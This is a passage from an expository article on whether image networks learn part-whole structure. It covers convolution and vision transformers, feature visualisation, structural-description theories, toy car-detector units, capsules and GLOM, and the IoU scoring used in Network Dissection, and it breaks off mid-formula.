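# Part-whole and compositional structure in the units and circuits of vision models

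## Units, features and circuits in an image network

An image network is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a judgement about it, most often the name of the main object. It computes this output through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over a million or more labelled pictures, to make the output less wrong. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, have found components inside image networks that respond to curves, wheels, dog heads and whole cars. They have also shown that the network computes some of the later components from earlier ones. Whether this evidence shows that the network has learned how objects are put together depends a good deal on how the network works.

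### Convolution, units and receptive fields

A convolutional network handles a picture as a stack of maps. At the input there are three, holding the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. A convolutional layer turns the stack it receives into a new one by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. At each stop the layer multiplies every weight in the filter by the number beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and writes the result into a new map. Then the filter moves along and the layer does the same again. For filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$, moving one position at a time:

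$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}W_{k,c}(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $a_c$ are the incoming maps, $W_{k,c}$ the weights and $b_k$ the constant. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes the larger of zero and the sum, so positive sums pass through and negative ones become zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear one.

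A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right slides over a map of brightness. At each position, it multiplies its weights by the brightness values beneath them and adds the products. Where the brightness is uniform, the sum is 0. Where the left column lies on black (0) and the right column on white (1), the sum is 3. Where white is on the left and black on the right, the sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The resulting map, called an activation map, therefore marks every place where the picture goes from dark to light, left to right. The channel of the layer that produces this map is a unit. (Many papers say "neuron", sometimes for the whole channel and sometimes for the channel at one position.) Because the same weights apply everywhere, a unit responds to the same edge wherever it appears in the picture.

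*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a network whose first layer has 96 units, each with a filter of 7 by 7 pixels across three colours, or 147 weights. From the second layer on, the filters slide over activation maps instead of pixels, so a unit can respond to one kind of edge in one place together with another kind in another. Many networks also use pooling between layers, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling makes the response steadier when an object shifts a little, but it loses some information about where things are.

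The receptive field of a unit is the region of the picture that can affect its value at one position, and it grows with depth because each filter gathers from several positions that were themselves gathered from several. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

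where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling neighbourhood in layer $l$ and $s_i$ the stride, the number of positions that layer $i$ moves at each step. In AlexNet, an influential network of 2012, the first filter is 11 pixels wide and moves 4 at a time, which gives a receptive field of 11. Pooling over 3 positions then adds 2 × 4 pixels and brings the width to 19. By then neighbouring positions lie 8 pixels apart, so a second filter of width 5 adds 4 × 8 and the field jumps to 51.

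These are upper limits, and units use much less. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the pictures that excited each unit most, covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 places in each picture, and recorded where this changed the unit's response. They did this for two networks with AlexNet's design. The table gives the results for the one they trained to recognise scenes.

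| Layer | Computed width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 |

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same shortfall by analysis. Pixels near the centre of the theoretical field have more paths to the unit, so influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape and fills only a fraction of the field. In later networks the theoretical field is often larger than the image (Araujo and colleagues calculate 483 pixels for ResNet-50), so a theoretical field that covers a whole car is poor evidence that the unit
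 uses all of it.

### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that an image network can work without convolution. Their vision transformer, or ViT, cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. It also adds one more vector, the class token, to the sequence and uses that token's final vector to predict the picture's label.

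Every layer then applies two operations. The first is attention, which moves information between patches. From each patch's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, and the match between one patch's query and another's key decides how much of the other's value flows across. For one attention head, with the queries, keys and values of all patches stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV$$

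The softmax turns each patch's match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $D_h$ is the number of entries in a query vector. Several attention heads run in parallel. The feed-forward block follows attention and processes each patch separately. It expands the patch's vector (from 768 numbers to 3,072 in the smallest of the three ViTs), applies a smooth variant of ReLU to each number, and shrinks the result back to its original size. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers counts as a unit in the transformer, and its values across the patches form an activation map much like that of a convolutional unit.

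Both operations add their results to the vector they work on rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper about language models, calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all layers communicate. The paper also points out that the stream has no privileged set of axes. If the whole space were rotated and the surrounding matrices rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. The units of the feed-forward block are better candidates for individual meaning, because the non-linear step acts on each of them separately.

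The difference in geometry matters more for questions about parts and wholes. A convolutional filter has a top and a bottom from the start, whereas a ViT's position embeddings carry no information about layout when training begins, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it does learn some of them. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position embeddings, and rows and columns were visible in the pattern of similarities. They also measured how far across the picture each attention head gathers information, which is the nearest counterpart to a receptive field. In the lowest layers, some heads spanned most of the picture while others stayed local, and the distance increased with depth.

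A handful of models recur throughout this research.

- AlexNet (2012) has eight layers. It won that year's contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, with an error rate that Zeiler and Fergus give as 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up.
- InceptionV1 (2014), also known as GoogLeNet, is a deeper convolutional network from Google. Its layers have names such as mixed3b, and "3b:379" means unit 379 of that layer.
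- ResNet (2015) is a family of convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input, so that very deep versions still train well.
- ViT (2020) is the transformer just described, in sizes from 86 million to 632 million weights.
- CLIP (2021), from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with their captions. Its image half exists in ResNet and ViT versions.
- DINOv2 (2023), from Meta, is a family of ViTs that learned from pictures alone, without labels or captions.

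### Features, directions and circuits

A unit is a piece of the network, whereas a feature is a property of the picture that the network tracks, such as the presence of a curve. A feature need not correspond to a single unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay that gave this line of work much of its vocabulary, propose that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in one layer: $f=\sum_k v_k a_k$. A single unit is the simplest direction, with every $v_k$ but one at zero. Other directions can be meaningful too. *Feature Visualization* (2017) adds a unit for black-and-white pictures to a unit for mosaics and gets a direction for black-and-white mosaics. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a combination of units may track one of those things more cleanly. Single units are still a reasonable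 place to look for features, because random directions in the same article often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units in adjacent layers is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight in the lower row means that the later unit responds more when the earlier unit is active just below the centre, and a negative weight means that it responds less. The connection can therefore record both which earlier unit matters and where. In a transformer, the corresponding links run through attention heads and the residual stream, where the position of a part relative to the whole cannot be read directly from a grid of weights.

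### Finding what a unit responds to

The simplest method is to run a large set of pictures through the network and collect the ones that excite a unit most, but this can mislead. *Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and collaborators, examines unit 3b:379 of InceptionV1. Many of the pictures that excite it most show clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector. Cammarata instead sampled pictures from the whole range of responses and sorted over 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations. The pictures with strong responses showed curves at one orientation, while those with weak responses largely showed curves that were too flat or slightly rotated.

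A photograph of a clock contains numerals and hands as well as curves, and a researcher cannot vary one of these at a time. Drawn stimuli make this possible, and visual neuroscientists have long used them on animals for that reason. The same study used drawings of curves in every orientation and with many degrees of bend. The best of them raised the response of unit 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and changing the colour made little difference. The method requires a guess about what the unit detects and a way to draw it, which is easy enough for curves. For a dog-head unit, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles, but they concede that such tests become laborious for higher-level features.

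Feature visualisation needs no guess. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes all pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x}$$

with $x$ the picture and $\eta$ the size of the step. The idea dates from 2009, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to make a representative picture of a whole class. Everything that appears in the picture is there because it raised the activation, which is a causal link that a collection of photographs cannot supply. Left to itself, however, the procedure ends in high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly and resembles nothing. Practitioners therefore add constraints: they penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or jitter and rotate the picture between steps, or confine the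 search to pictures that a second network deems realistic. The more realistic the constraint, the harder it is to tell what came from the unit and what from the constraint. The difficulty has lasted. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still report that traditional methods often produce artefacts and repetitive patterns, and they steer the search with statistics of real image features.

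An optimised picture can also show just one facet of a unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) notes that a unit for grocery stores has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront. *Feature Visualization* gives an example involving object parts. The optimised picture for one unit in layer mixed4a showed eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several pictures to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and their main common feature was fur. A photograph of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur also excited the unit. A name such as "dog-head detector" is therefore a conjecture that the other methods may overturn.

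### Edges, then parts, then objects

The familiar account of what image networks learn grew out of pictures showing what their units respond to. For each unit in a sample, Zeiler and Fergus traced the nine strongest responses back through the layers to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 of their network responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

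Zhou and colleagues measured this progression a year later. They showed paid participants the 60 picture regions that most strongly activated each unit and asked them to name the common theme, mark the regions that did not fit, and place the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple elements to scenes. Simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the late ones. In the network trained on ImageNet, units for object parts were most common around the fourth convolutional layer. The network trained only to recognise scenes had more object detectors than the ImageNet one, although it was trained without object labels. The proportions changed across layers, but the layers did not form distinct stages. The trend also excludes many units, because only about 60% in each layer met the threshold of 75% of their regions fitting the theme.

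By 2017 the account had become more definite. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short summary of the longer article, describes a network in which each stage uses the one before it: textures are built from edges, patterns from textures, and object parts from patterns. The pictures from 2013 and 2014 cannot establish that one stage uses another, because they show only which detectors appear at which depth. A dog-face unit that follows a layer of texture units might be assembling eyes and a nose, or it might be responding to fur with dark spots in it. The sequence from edges to parts to objects is best treated as a hypothesis about how the later units arise.

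In one test that went beyond visualizing features, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five frontal photographs of dogs and measured whether the network's internal values changed in the same way. In layer 5, the mismatch between photographs was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. In layer 7, the difference between face parts and random regions almost disappeared. The result suggests that layer 5 responds similarly to left eyes in different pictures, but five photographs is a small sample, and a unit that responded to eyes anywhere in a face could produce the same consistency.

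The best-known example in the field has the same ambiguity. A unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars, and it takes input from window detectors in the upper part of its filter and wheel detectors in the lower part. The network may have stored something about how cars are built, or it may only have added another layer of detectors, for a more complex pattern that cars happen to fit.

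## What a network would need in order to know an object's structure

Choosing between those two readings of the car detector requires an account of what it means to know an object's structure. Psychologists and philosophers argued about this long before image networks worked well. In a feature hierarchy, each layer detects more complex patterns than the one before, and an object is just a very complex pattern. A structural description lists an object's parts and their relations, such as one part sitting above another or joining its side. Both schemes can include a wheel detector, but only a structural description represents the wheel's relation to the car separately from the response "car".

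Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, make a similar distinction for the cortex. In their theory, a parent object and the child object it contains are both whole objects, and feedback connections help the cortex learn the specific spatial relation between them. On the usual view, each level of the cortex handles more complex features than the one before, and complete objects emerge only after several levels.

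### Parts in relations

Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) gave a detailed theory of structural descriptions in human vision. It proposed that people divide an image at its sharp concavities and match each piece to one of about 36 simple volumes, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Geons are distinguished by simple properties of their edges (straight or curved, parallel or not) that stay the same from most viewpoints. The visual system then compares the arrangement of geons with descriptions in memory.

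The arrangement matters because the same geons can make different objects. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc on top makes a pail. Biederman counted how many distinctions of this kind a pair of geons allows: three relative sizes, 2.4 vertical relations (above, below or beside, which he took to apply to 80% of objects), two kinds of join, and a long or short surface at the join for each geon. The number of possible two-geon objects is then

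$$36\times 36\times(3\times 2.4\times 2\times 2\times 2)\approx 74{,}649$$

A third geon multiplies this by 36 × 57.6, bringing the total to about 154 million. By his liberal estimate, people can tell apart some 30,000 objects. Without the relations, three geons from a set of 36 form only 8,436 collections, too few for each object to have its own.

In experiments that Biederman reports, people saw line drawings of 36 common objects for a tenth of a second and named them. They could name an object accurately when its drawing had only two or three of its components, such as an airplane reduced from nine components to a fuselage and two wings. The remaining components stayed in their proper places, so the result fits either a stored description of parts and relations or a stored pattern that tolerates gaps. Biederman grants that no experiment had tested his particular set of geons. For judging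 image networks, the geons matter less than the form of the description, which combines a vocabulary of parts with a set of relations, so that some objects differ only in their relations.

### Does a car unit have a wheel in it?

Fodor and Pylyshyn set a stricter standard in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argue that a representation has constituent structure only when its parts are themselves representations. For example, the sentence "John loves Mary" literally contains the word "Mary", which has a meaning of its own. They criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units, because in their view such networks lack constituents.

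Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that represents the concept of a cup by a set of active features, one of which is "has a handle". They argue that calling the handle feature a part of the cup representation confuses a fact about cups with a fact about how the representation is built. In the same way, the word "bachelor" does not contain the phrase "unmarried man", even though bachelors are unmarried men.

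They make the same point about circuit diagrams. An arrow from a wheel unit or a window unit to a car unit means only that activity in one affects activity in the other, even though the drawing looks like a diagram of a car's parts. The car unit outputs a number, and no part of that number stands for a wheel. If they are right, a researcher could trace every connection into a car detector without showing that the network represents a wheel as part of a car.

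Giving the network features for roles as well as for things is not enough once it has to represent two facts at once, as Fodor and Pylyshyn show with sentences. The features "John as agent", "loves", "Mary as patient", "Bill as agent", "hates" and "Sally as patient" fit both the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally and the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Pictures raise the same difficulty. If a network detects a white cylinder, a blue cylinder, an arc on a side and an arc on a top, the picture may show a white cup and a blue pail, or a blue cup and a white pail. Keeping track of which part or property goes with which object is called the binding problem.

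The network could have a separate feature for every combination, such as "white cylinder with an arc on its side". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that the number of features would then explode. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject the premise of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument because researchers had already made many attempts to implement structured representations in networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already granted that a network can implement a symbol system, but they held that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a network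 is either only a set of associations or only an implementation, and disputes the argument behind it. Smolensky (1990) also rejects the dilemma, holding that networks are neither the opposite of symbolic systems nor simply a way to build them.

A little arithmetic shows how numbers can hold structure without a written symbol. Let the vector $w=(1,0)^\top$ stand for a wheel and $g=(0,1)^\top$ for a window, and let $b=(1,0)^\top$ and $t=(0,1)^\top$ stand for the places "bottom" and "top". Multiplying a part by its place gives a small grid of numbers, and adding the grids gives a representation of the whole arrangement:

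$$M_{\text{upright}}=wb^\top+gt^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{inverted}}=wt^\top+gb^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two cars contain the same parts but get different grids. Multiplying each grid by $t$ gives the part at the top: $M_{\text{upright}}\,t=g$, a window, and $M_{\text{inverted}}\,t=w$, a wheel. A layer with fixed weights can do this multiplication. With longer vectors, the information can spread over every number in the grid, so that no single number means "wheel at the bottom". The same multiplication still works as long as the vectors for different places are at right angles.

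Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that this scheme is a symbol system implemented in numbers. That may be so, but a network that held an object's parts and their places in this form would have structural knowledge whether or not the form is called symbolic. Their argument does show that connections from part units to a whole unit are not enough evidence of structural knowledge.

### Where a connection can store a role

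*Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (Hinton, 1988) points out that a part-whole relation involves three things: the part, the whole, and the role the part plays in the whole. A connection joins only two units, so it has no place for the role. Hinton's example is a word-reading network by James McClelland and David Rumelhart, which handles four-letter words and has four units for the letter H, one for each position. Each unit stands for both a letter and its role, and the network must store the same information about the shape of an H four times.

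Hinton considered a single letter recogniser that looks at one position after another. It would store the knowledge only once, but it could not recognise all the letters at the same time. He called this a dilemma for any system whose knowledge is in its connections, because such a system can share the knowledge or work in parallel, but not both.

Convolution avoids much of this dilemma. A wheel unit's activation map is in effect hundreds of wheel detectors that share one set of weights. The connection from the wheel unit to a later unit is a grid of weights, so it can record the part (which earlier unit), the whole (which later unit) and the role (which cell of the grid) without a symbol.

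The role is crude, however, because the cells refer to directions in the picture, not on the object. If the car tips onto its side, its wheels fall into other cells, although they are still in the same place on the car. Such roles also do not carry over between scales. Hinton's example is a room with a picture of another room on its wall. The same knowledge of rooms should apply to both, but a network with fixed detectors for large rooms and for small details would have to learn it twice.

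### Two units that detect cars

A toy case makes the requirements concrete. Suppose that a wheel detector and a window detector each output 1 where their part is present and 0 elsewhere, and that a car seen from the side has two wheels and one window. Two later units read these detectors:

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel}_{\text{bottom left}}+\text{wheel}_{\text{bottom right}}+\text{window}_{\text{top}}-2)$$

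$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{all wheels}+\text{all windows}-2)$$

An upright car gives 3 − 2 = 1 in both A and B. When the car is upside down, none of its parts is in the position A responds to, so A's sum is −2 and ReLU turns it into 0. B still counts three parts and gives 1.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 1 | 1 |
| Upside-down car | 0 | 1 |
| Wall with three windows | 0 | 1 |
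| Car with its right wheel hidden | 0 | 0 |
| The same car, with a truck's wheel in the gap | 1 | 1 |

The two units might be hard to tell apart on ordinary street photographs, since the cars in them are nearly always upright. But the units contain different information about cars, and four tests reveal the difference. Each test checks for something the previous ones don't.

The test of presence is whether the network has part detectors, meaning units or directions that respond mainly to parts such as wheels or windows. Without them, the network cannot represent an object's structure in terms of its parts. Both toy units pass because the example supplies the detectors. The test is harder to apply to a real network, where a unit that fires on wheels may also fire on plates or clocks.

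A network can have wheel detectors without using them to recognise cars. It might rely on shiny paint above grey asphalt instead. To pass the test of assembly, the network must therefore compute the whole from the parts. A and B also pass this test, because their only inputs are wheels and windows.

The test of arrangement is whether the response depends on how the parts fit together, as in Biederman's example of the cup and pail. B fails, which makes it the purest case of a feature hierarchy, a more complex detector with no record of layout. A passes, as would the car detector in InceptionV1 if its response really comes from its upper window weights and lower wheel weights. Researchers can also apply this test without examining the network's internals, by rearranging the parts in a picture and checking whether the model's answer changes.

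A nevertheless fails the test of binding and reuse, which requires a network to use the same part detectors for different objects and to assign each part to the right object. In the last row of the table, the wheel at the bottom right belongs to a neighbouring truck, but A receives the inputs 1, 1 and 1, just as it does from a complete car. Because the inputs are the same in both cases and carry no information about which vehicle the wheel belongs to, no change to A's three weights or its threshold would make its outputs differ.

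Binding and reuse belong in a single test because a network can easily achieve one by giving up the other. If it had separate detectors for car wheels and truck wheels, A could take input only from the car-wheel detector, and the stray wheel would cause no error. But the network would then have to learn about wheels separately for each vehicle, as the word-reading network had to learn the letter H separately for each position. A general wheel detector lets the network use the same knowledge for cars, trucks and prams, but because they all share the detector, its output does not show which of them a wheel belongs to.

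### A difference of degree

A and B look like different kinds of thing, but a continuous series of units connects them. Let a unit count each part in its proper place as 1 and each misplaced part as $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, and subtract 2 as before. With $\alpha=0$ this is A, and with $\alpha=1$ it is B. An upright car always gives 1. For an upside-down car, with all three parts out of place, the response is

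$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3\alpha-2)$$

At $\alpha=0.9$ the response to the upside-down car is 0.7, so the unit only mildly prefers upright cars. Sensitivity to arrangement is therefore a matter of degree, and a study that reports it as a plain yes or no loses information. For every $\alpha$ up to two thirds, the response to the upside-down car is 0, so a unit with a strict layout can't be distinguished from one with a fairly loose layout by its response to this picture, but it can be by reading the weights.

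Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, define structure itself as a matter of amount. They work with data of any sort and start from the best model of each piece, roughly the set of regularities that allows the shortest description of it. Call the two parts $p$ and $q$, the whole that they make up $z$, and their best models $\mu_p$, $\mu_q$ and $\mu_z$. The amount of new compositional structure is then

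$$S(p,q)=K(\mu_z\mid \mu_p,\mu_q)$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the model of the whole from the models of the parts. They explain the idea with computer code. Two unrelated programs placed side by side score near zero, because the library of functions that best serves the pair is just the two separate libraries together. Two programs that merely use the same library score near zero as well. The score rises when joining the programs makes it worthwhile to write a new function that neither needed alone.

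The definition fits the contrast between the toy units. Given good models of wheels and windows, describing B requires only adding that three of them should be present, while describing A also requires specifying their places. But Elmoznino and colleagues measure structure in strings and images, not knowledge in a trained network, and they rely on approximations in practice because $K$ is uncomputable in general. Their work supports the view that structure is a matter of degree, but it does not provide a way to measure how much structure a car detector has learned.

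Binding is harder to treat as a matter of degree than arrangement is. A network may assign parts correctly in 60% or 95% of pictures, but unit A lacked an input, and gradually adjusting existing weights can't supply it. Another mechanism has to carry the information about which parts go together.

### Mechanisms for binding: capsules and GLOM

A network could mark parts of the same object as a temporary group. Biederman's *Human Image Understanding* describes a network that joins independent units for the duration of one image by making them active in synchrony. The same cylinder unit and "above" unit can help represent a lamp in one image and a different object in another, so the network needs far fewer units than it would with one for every combination. When too many groups are active at once, some synchronize by accident and recognition suffers.

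Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built the binding into the flow of information between layers. A capsule is a group of units devoted to one type of thing, and its output is a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that the thing is present. Its direction encodes the pose (position, size and orientation) along with other properties such as the thickness of a line. For each capsule $i$ and each possible parent $j$ in the next layer, the network stores a matrix $W_{ij}$ that turns the pose of the part into a prediction about the whole:

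$$\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i,\qquad s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}$$

The parent's output $v_j$ is the sum $s_j$ shrunk to a length below 1. The numbers $c_{ij}$ set how much of a part's output goes to each parent. For each part, they start out equal and always add up to 1. The network then compares each prediction with the parent's output by taking the dot product $v_j\cdot\hat u_{j|i}$, and raises the share going to parents whose outputs match the part's predictions. Three rounds of these updates were enough.

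In the toy case, the window and the left wheel would predict a car of the same size in the same place. The truck's wheel, if larger, would predict a larger car, which would match no other part's prediction. Its prediction of a truck would better match those of the truck's other parts, so its share for the truck would grow and its share for the car would shrink. The method relies on differences in pose, so a truck wheel of exactly the right size in exactly the right place would still fit the car.

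Sabour and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. When they laid one digit over another, with the boxes around them overlapping by 80% on average, the capsule network's error was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network with about twice as many weights. With a single round of routing, the capsule network's error rose to 7.5%, which suggests that the repeated comparison accounts for much of the gain. They also trained both kinds of network on digits that only shifted position and tested them on digits that were also slightly rotated, stretched or skewed. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network got 66% right. Digits have no labelled parts, though, so these results are better evidence for routing as a way to separate overlapping objects than for a stored list of parts.

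Capsules did not become a standard tool. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, admits that they had not scaled well to larger datasets, and he traces the weakness to their fixed types. Fixed types bring back the conflict between binding and reuse, because a designer, or training, must decide whether a car's headlight and an animal's eye are the same kind of part. If one capsule represents both, it cannot predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if each has its own capsule, the network cannot exploit the similar positions of headlights on cars and eyes on faces.

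Hinton's proposal, GLOM, gives up the fixed types. It is meant to let a network whose weights stay the same build a different tree of parts and wholes for each image. At every location in the image, GLOM keeps one vector for each level of the hierarchy. A spot on a nostril would have separate vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. The network repeatedly updates each vector with a weighted average of its previous value, predictions from the levels below and above, and the vectors at the same level in nearby locations, with most weight on the similar ones. This makes similar neighbouring vectors more alike. Hinton expects them to settle into islands of nearly identical vectors, with each island representing one node of the tree.

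On this scheme, the network would not treat the stray wheel as part of the car. The wheel's location could have much the same wheel vector as the car's wheels, so the network reuses what it knows about wheels. But one level up, that location would share its vector with the rest of the truck. Hinton argues that this avoids the binding problem because the location does the binding, assuming each location holds at most one part at each level. Capsules rely on a similar restriction, that one place holds at most one thing of a given type. Both would therefore struggle with a reflection in a car window.

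GLOM was a design on paper in 2021, without experiments. *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* lists a 2022 test of it, by Laura Culp, Sara Sabour and Hinton, on inferring wholes from ambiguous parts. Capsules and GLOM matter here mainly because they specify what an ordinary image network would have to do by some other route, and may well do. Capsules were partly a response to the complaint that convolutional networks do not use the fixed relation between the pose of a part and the pose of its whole, but Hinton adds that "appearances can be deceptive". The many channels at one position could jointly encode a part's pose more finely than the spacing of the grid suggests, so a network's design does not settle what it has learned.

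### What the weights store and what one image activates

Hinton's account of GLOM also distinguishes the spatial relations between parts and wholes, which are stored in the weights and stay the same from every viewpoint, from the pose of a particular nose or face, which is represented in the activity and changes with every picture. The word "representation" tends to blur the two. In the toy unit, the weight on the bottom-left wheel stores the fact that cars have a wheel there, and the 1 that arrives through it signals that a wheel is there now. Structural knowledge, as lasting information about how objects are built, must be in the weights, and activity during one image can only be evidence for it.

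A system can represent an object's structure in its activity without having that structure stored in its weights, and vice versa. Biederman opens his article with a drawing of a nonsense object loosely resembling a hot-dog cart. People who have never seen it agree almost unanimously on how it divides into a block, a cylinder, a funnel and so on. They form a structured description on the spot, without a stored one to draw on. Unit A, by contrast, stores a layout in its weights, but when it responds to a car it passes on a single number, from which no later layer can recover where the wheels are. The wheel map in the earlier layer still holds their positions, but nothing connects those particular wheels to the response "car". Studies that find organised activity in a network and studies that find organised weights therefore address different questions.

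It is also debatable whether a stored layout counts as knowledge if the network can use it for only one purpose. Suppose that a hedge hides the right wheel of the car. People who know how cars are built expect a wheel behind the hedge and can point to where it should be. Unit A outputs 0. If its threshold is lowered from 2 to 1, it outputs 1 for the half-hidden car, but also for a bicycle, which has two wheels and no window. The network does not produce a wheel at the bottom right with either threshold. A researcher could read the wheel's expected position from the weights, or turn it into a picture with feature visualisation, but then the researcher's procedure would be making the inference rather than the network.

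Hinton thought networks should do this kind of inference well. *Inference and reasoning* (2016), a blog post, quotes his 1990 paper *Mapping Part-Whole Hierarchies into Connectionist Networks*, which calls it "intuitive inference". The network holds some units at their known values while the rest settle into a stable state, and the connection strengths supply the knowledge that fills the gap. This requires influence from the whole back to its parts. The face model in *Neural Models for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Riesenhuber and Dayan, 1996) likewise relies on pathways in both directions, one for analysis and one for synthesis. In GLOM, a top-down network takes the face vector and a location and predicts a nose at some locations and a mouth at others. Hinton would train the system to restore missing regions of pictures, which would reward this ability.

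Inference about hidden parts is better treated as stronger evidence of structural knowledge, where someone finds it, than as a requirement alongside the four tests. A network trained only to name the main object in a picture gets no reward for locating a wheel behind a hedge, so its failure to do so would be weak evidence that its weights contain no information about where wheels go. Requiring such inference would confuse what a network has stored with what its training gave it occasion to do with it. There is a case for the requirement, since Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that structure counts only if the system's operations depend on it, and knowledge that serves a single fixed response seems closer to a reflex. But the layout in unit A does affect what the unit does, because it is why an upside-down car gives 0.

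## Matching units to labelled parts and objects

The test of presence is whether a network has detectors for parts. A name such as "wheel detector" is weak evidence if it is based on one researcher's impression of a few pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each unit instead. They gathered pictures in which people had outlined wheels, legs, lamps and many other things, and measured how much of each unit's strongest responses fell inside the outlines.

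### Scoring a unit against outlines

The outlines come from Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of annotated photographs. It has labels for 584 objects, 234 object parts and 468 scenes, along with 90 materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can carry several. A black pixel that one of the original collections assigned to "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. All animals share a single "leg" label, so a unit that responds only to cats' legs scores lower because it misses the legs of other animals. Broden also drops words such as "left" and "top", so its labels do not record where on an object a part belongs.

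Network dissection treats every unit in the same way. It runs all the pictures through the network, collects the values in the unit's activation maps, and sets a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of them exceed. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, conv5, has 13 × 13 = 169 positions per picture, so on average fewer than one position per picture passes. The method then enlarges each activation map to the size of the picture, interpolating between neighbouring positions, and marks the region where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is this region for unit $k$ in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that carries the label $c$, the score is their intersection over union, or IoU:

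$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums are over the pixels of every picture in the collection that has labels of the same category as $c$. For "wheel", these are the pictures with annotated parts.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and where several concepts qualify they keep the best. The cut-off is lenient. Suppose that the unit's region and the wheels each cover 10,000 pixels and have 770 in common. Together they cover 20,000 − 770 = 19,230 pixels, and the score is 770/19,230, or just over 0.04. In general, if two regions of equal area share a fraction $o$ of that area,

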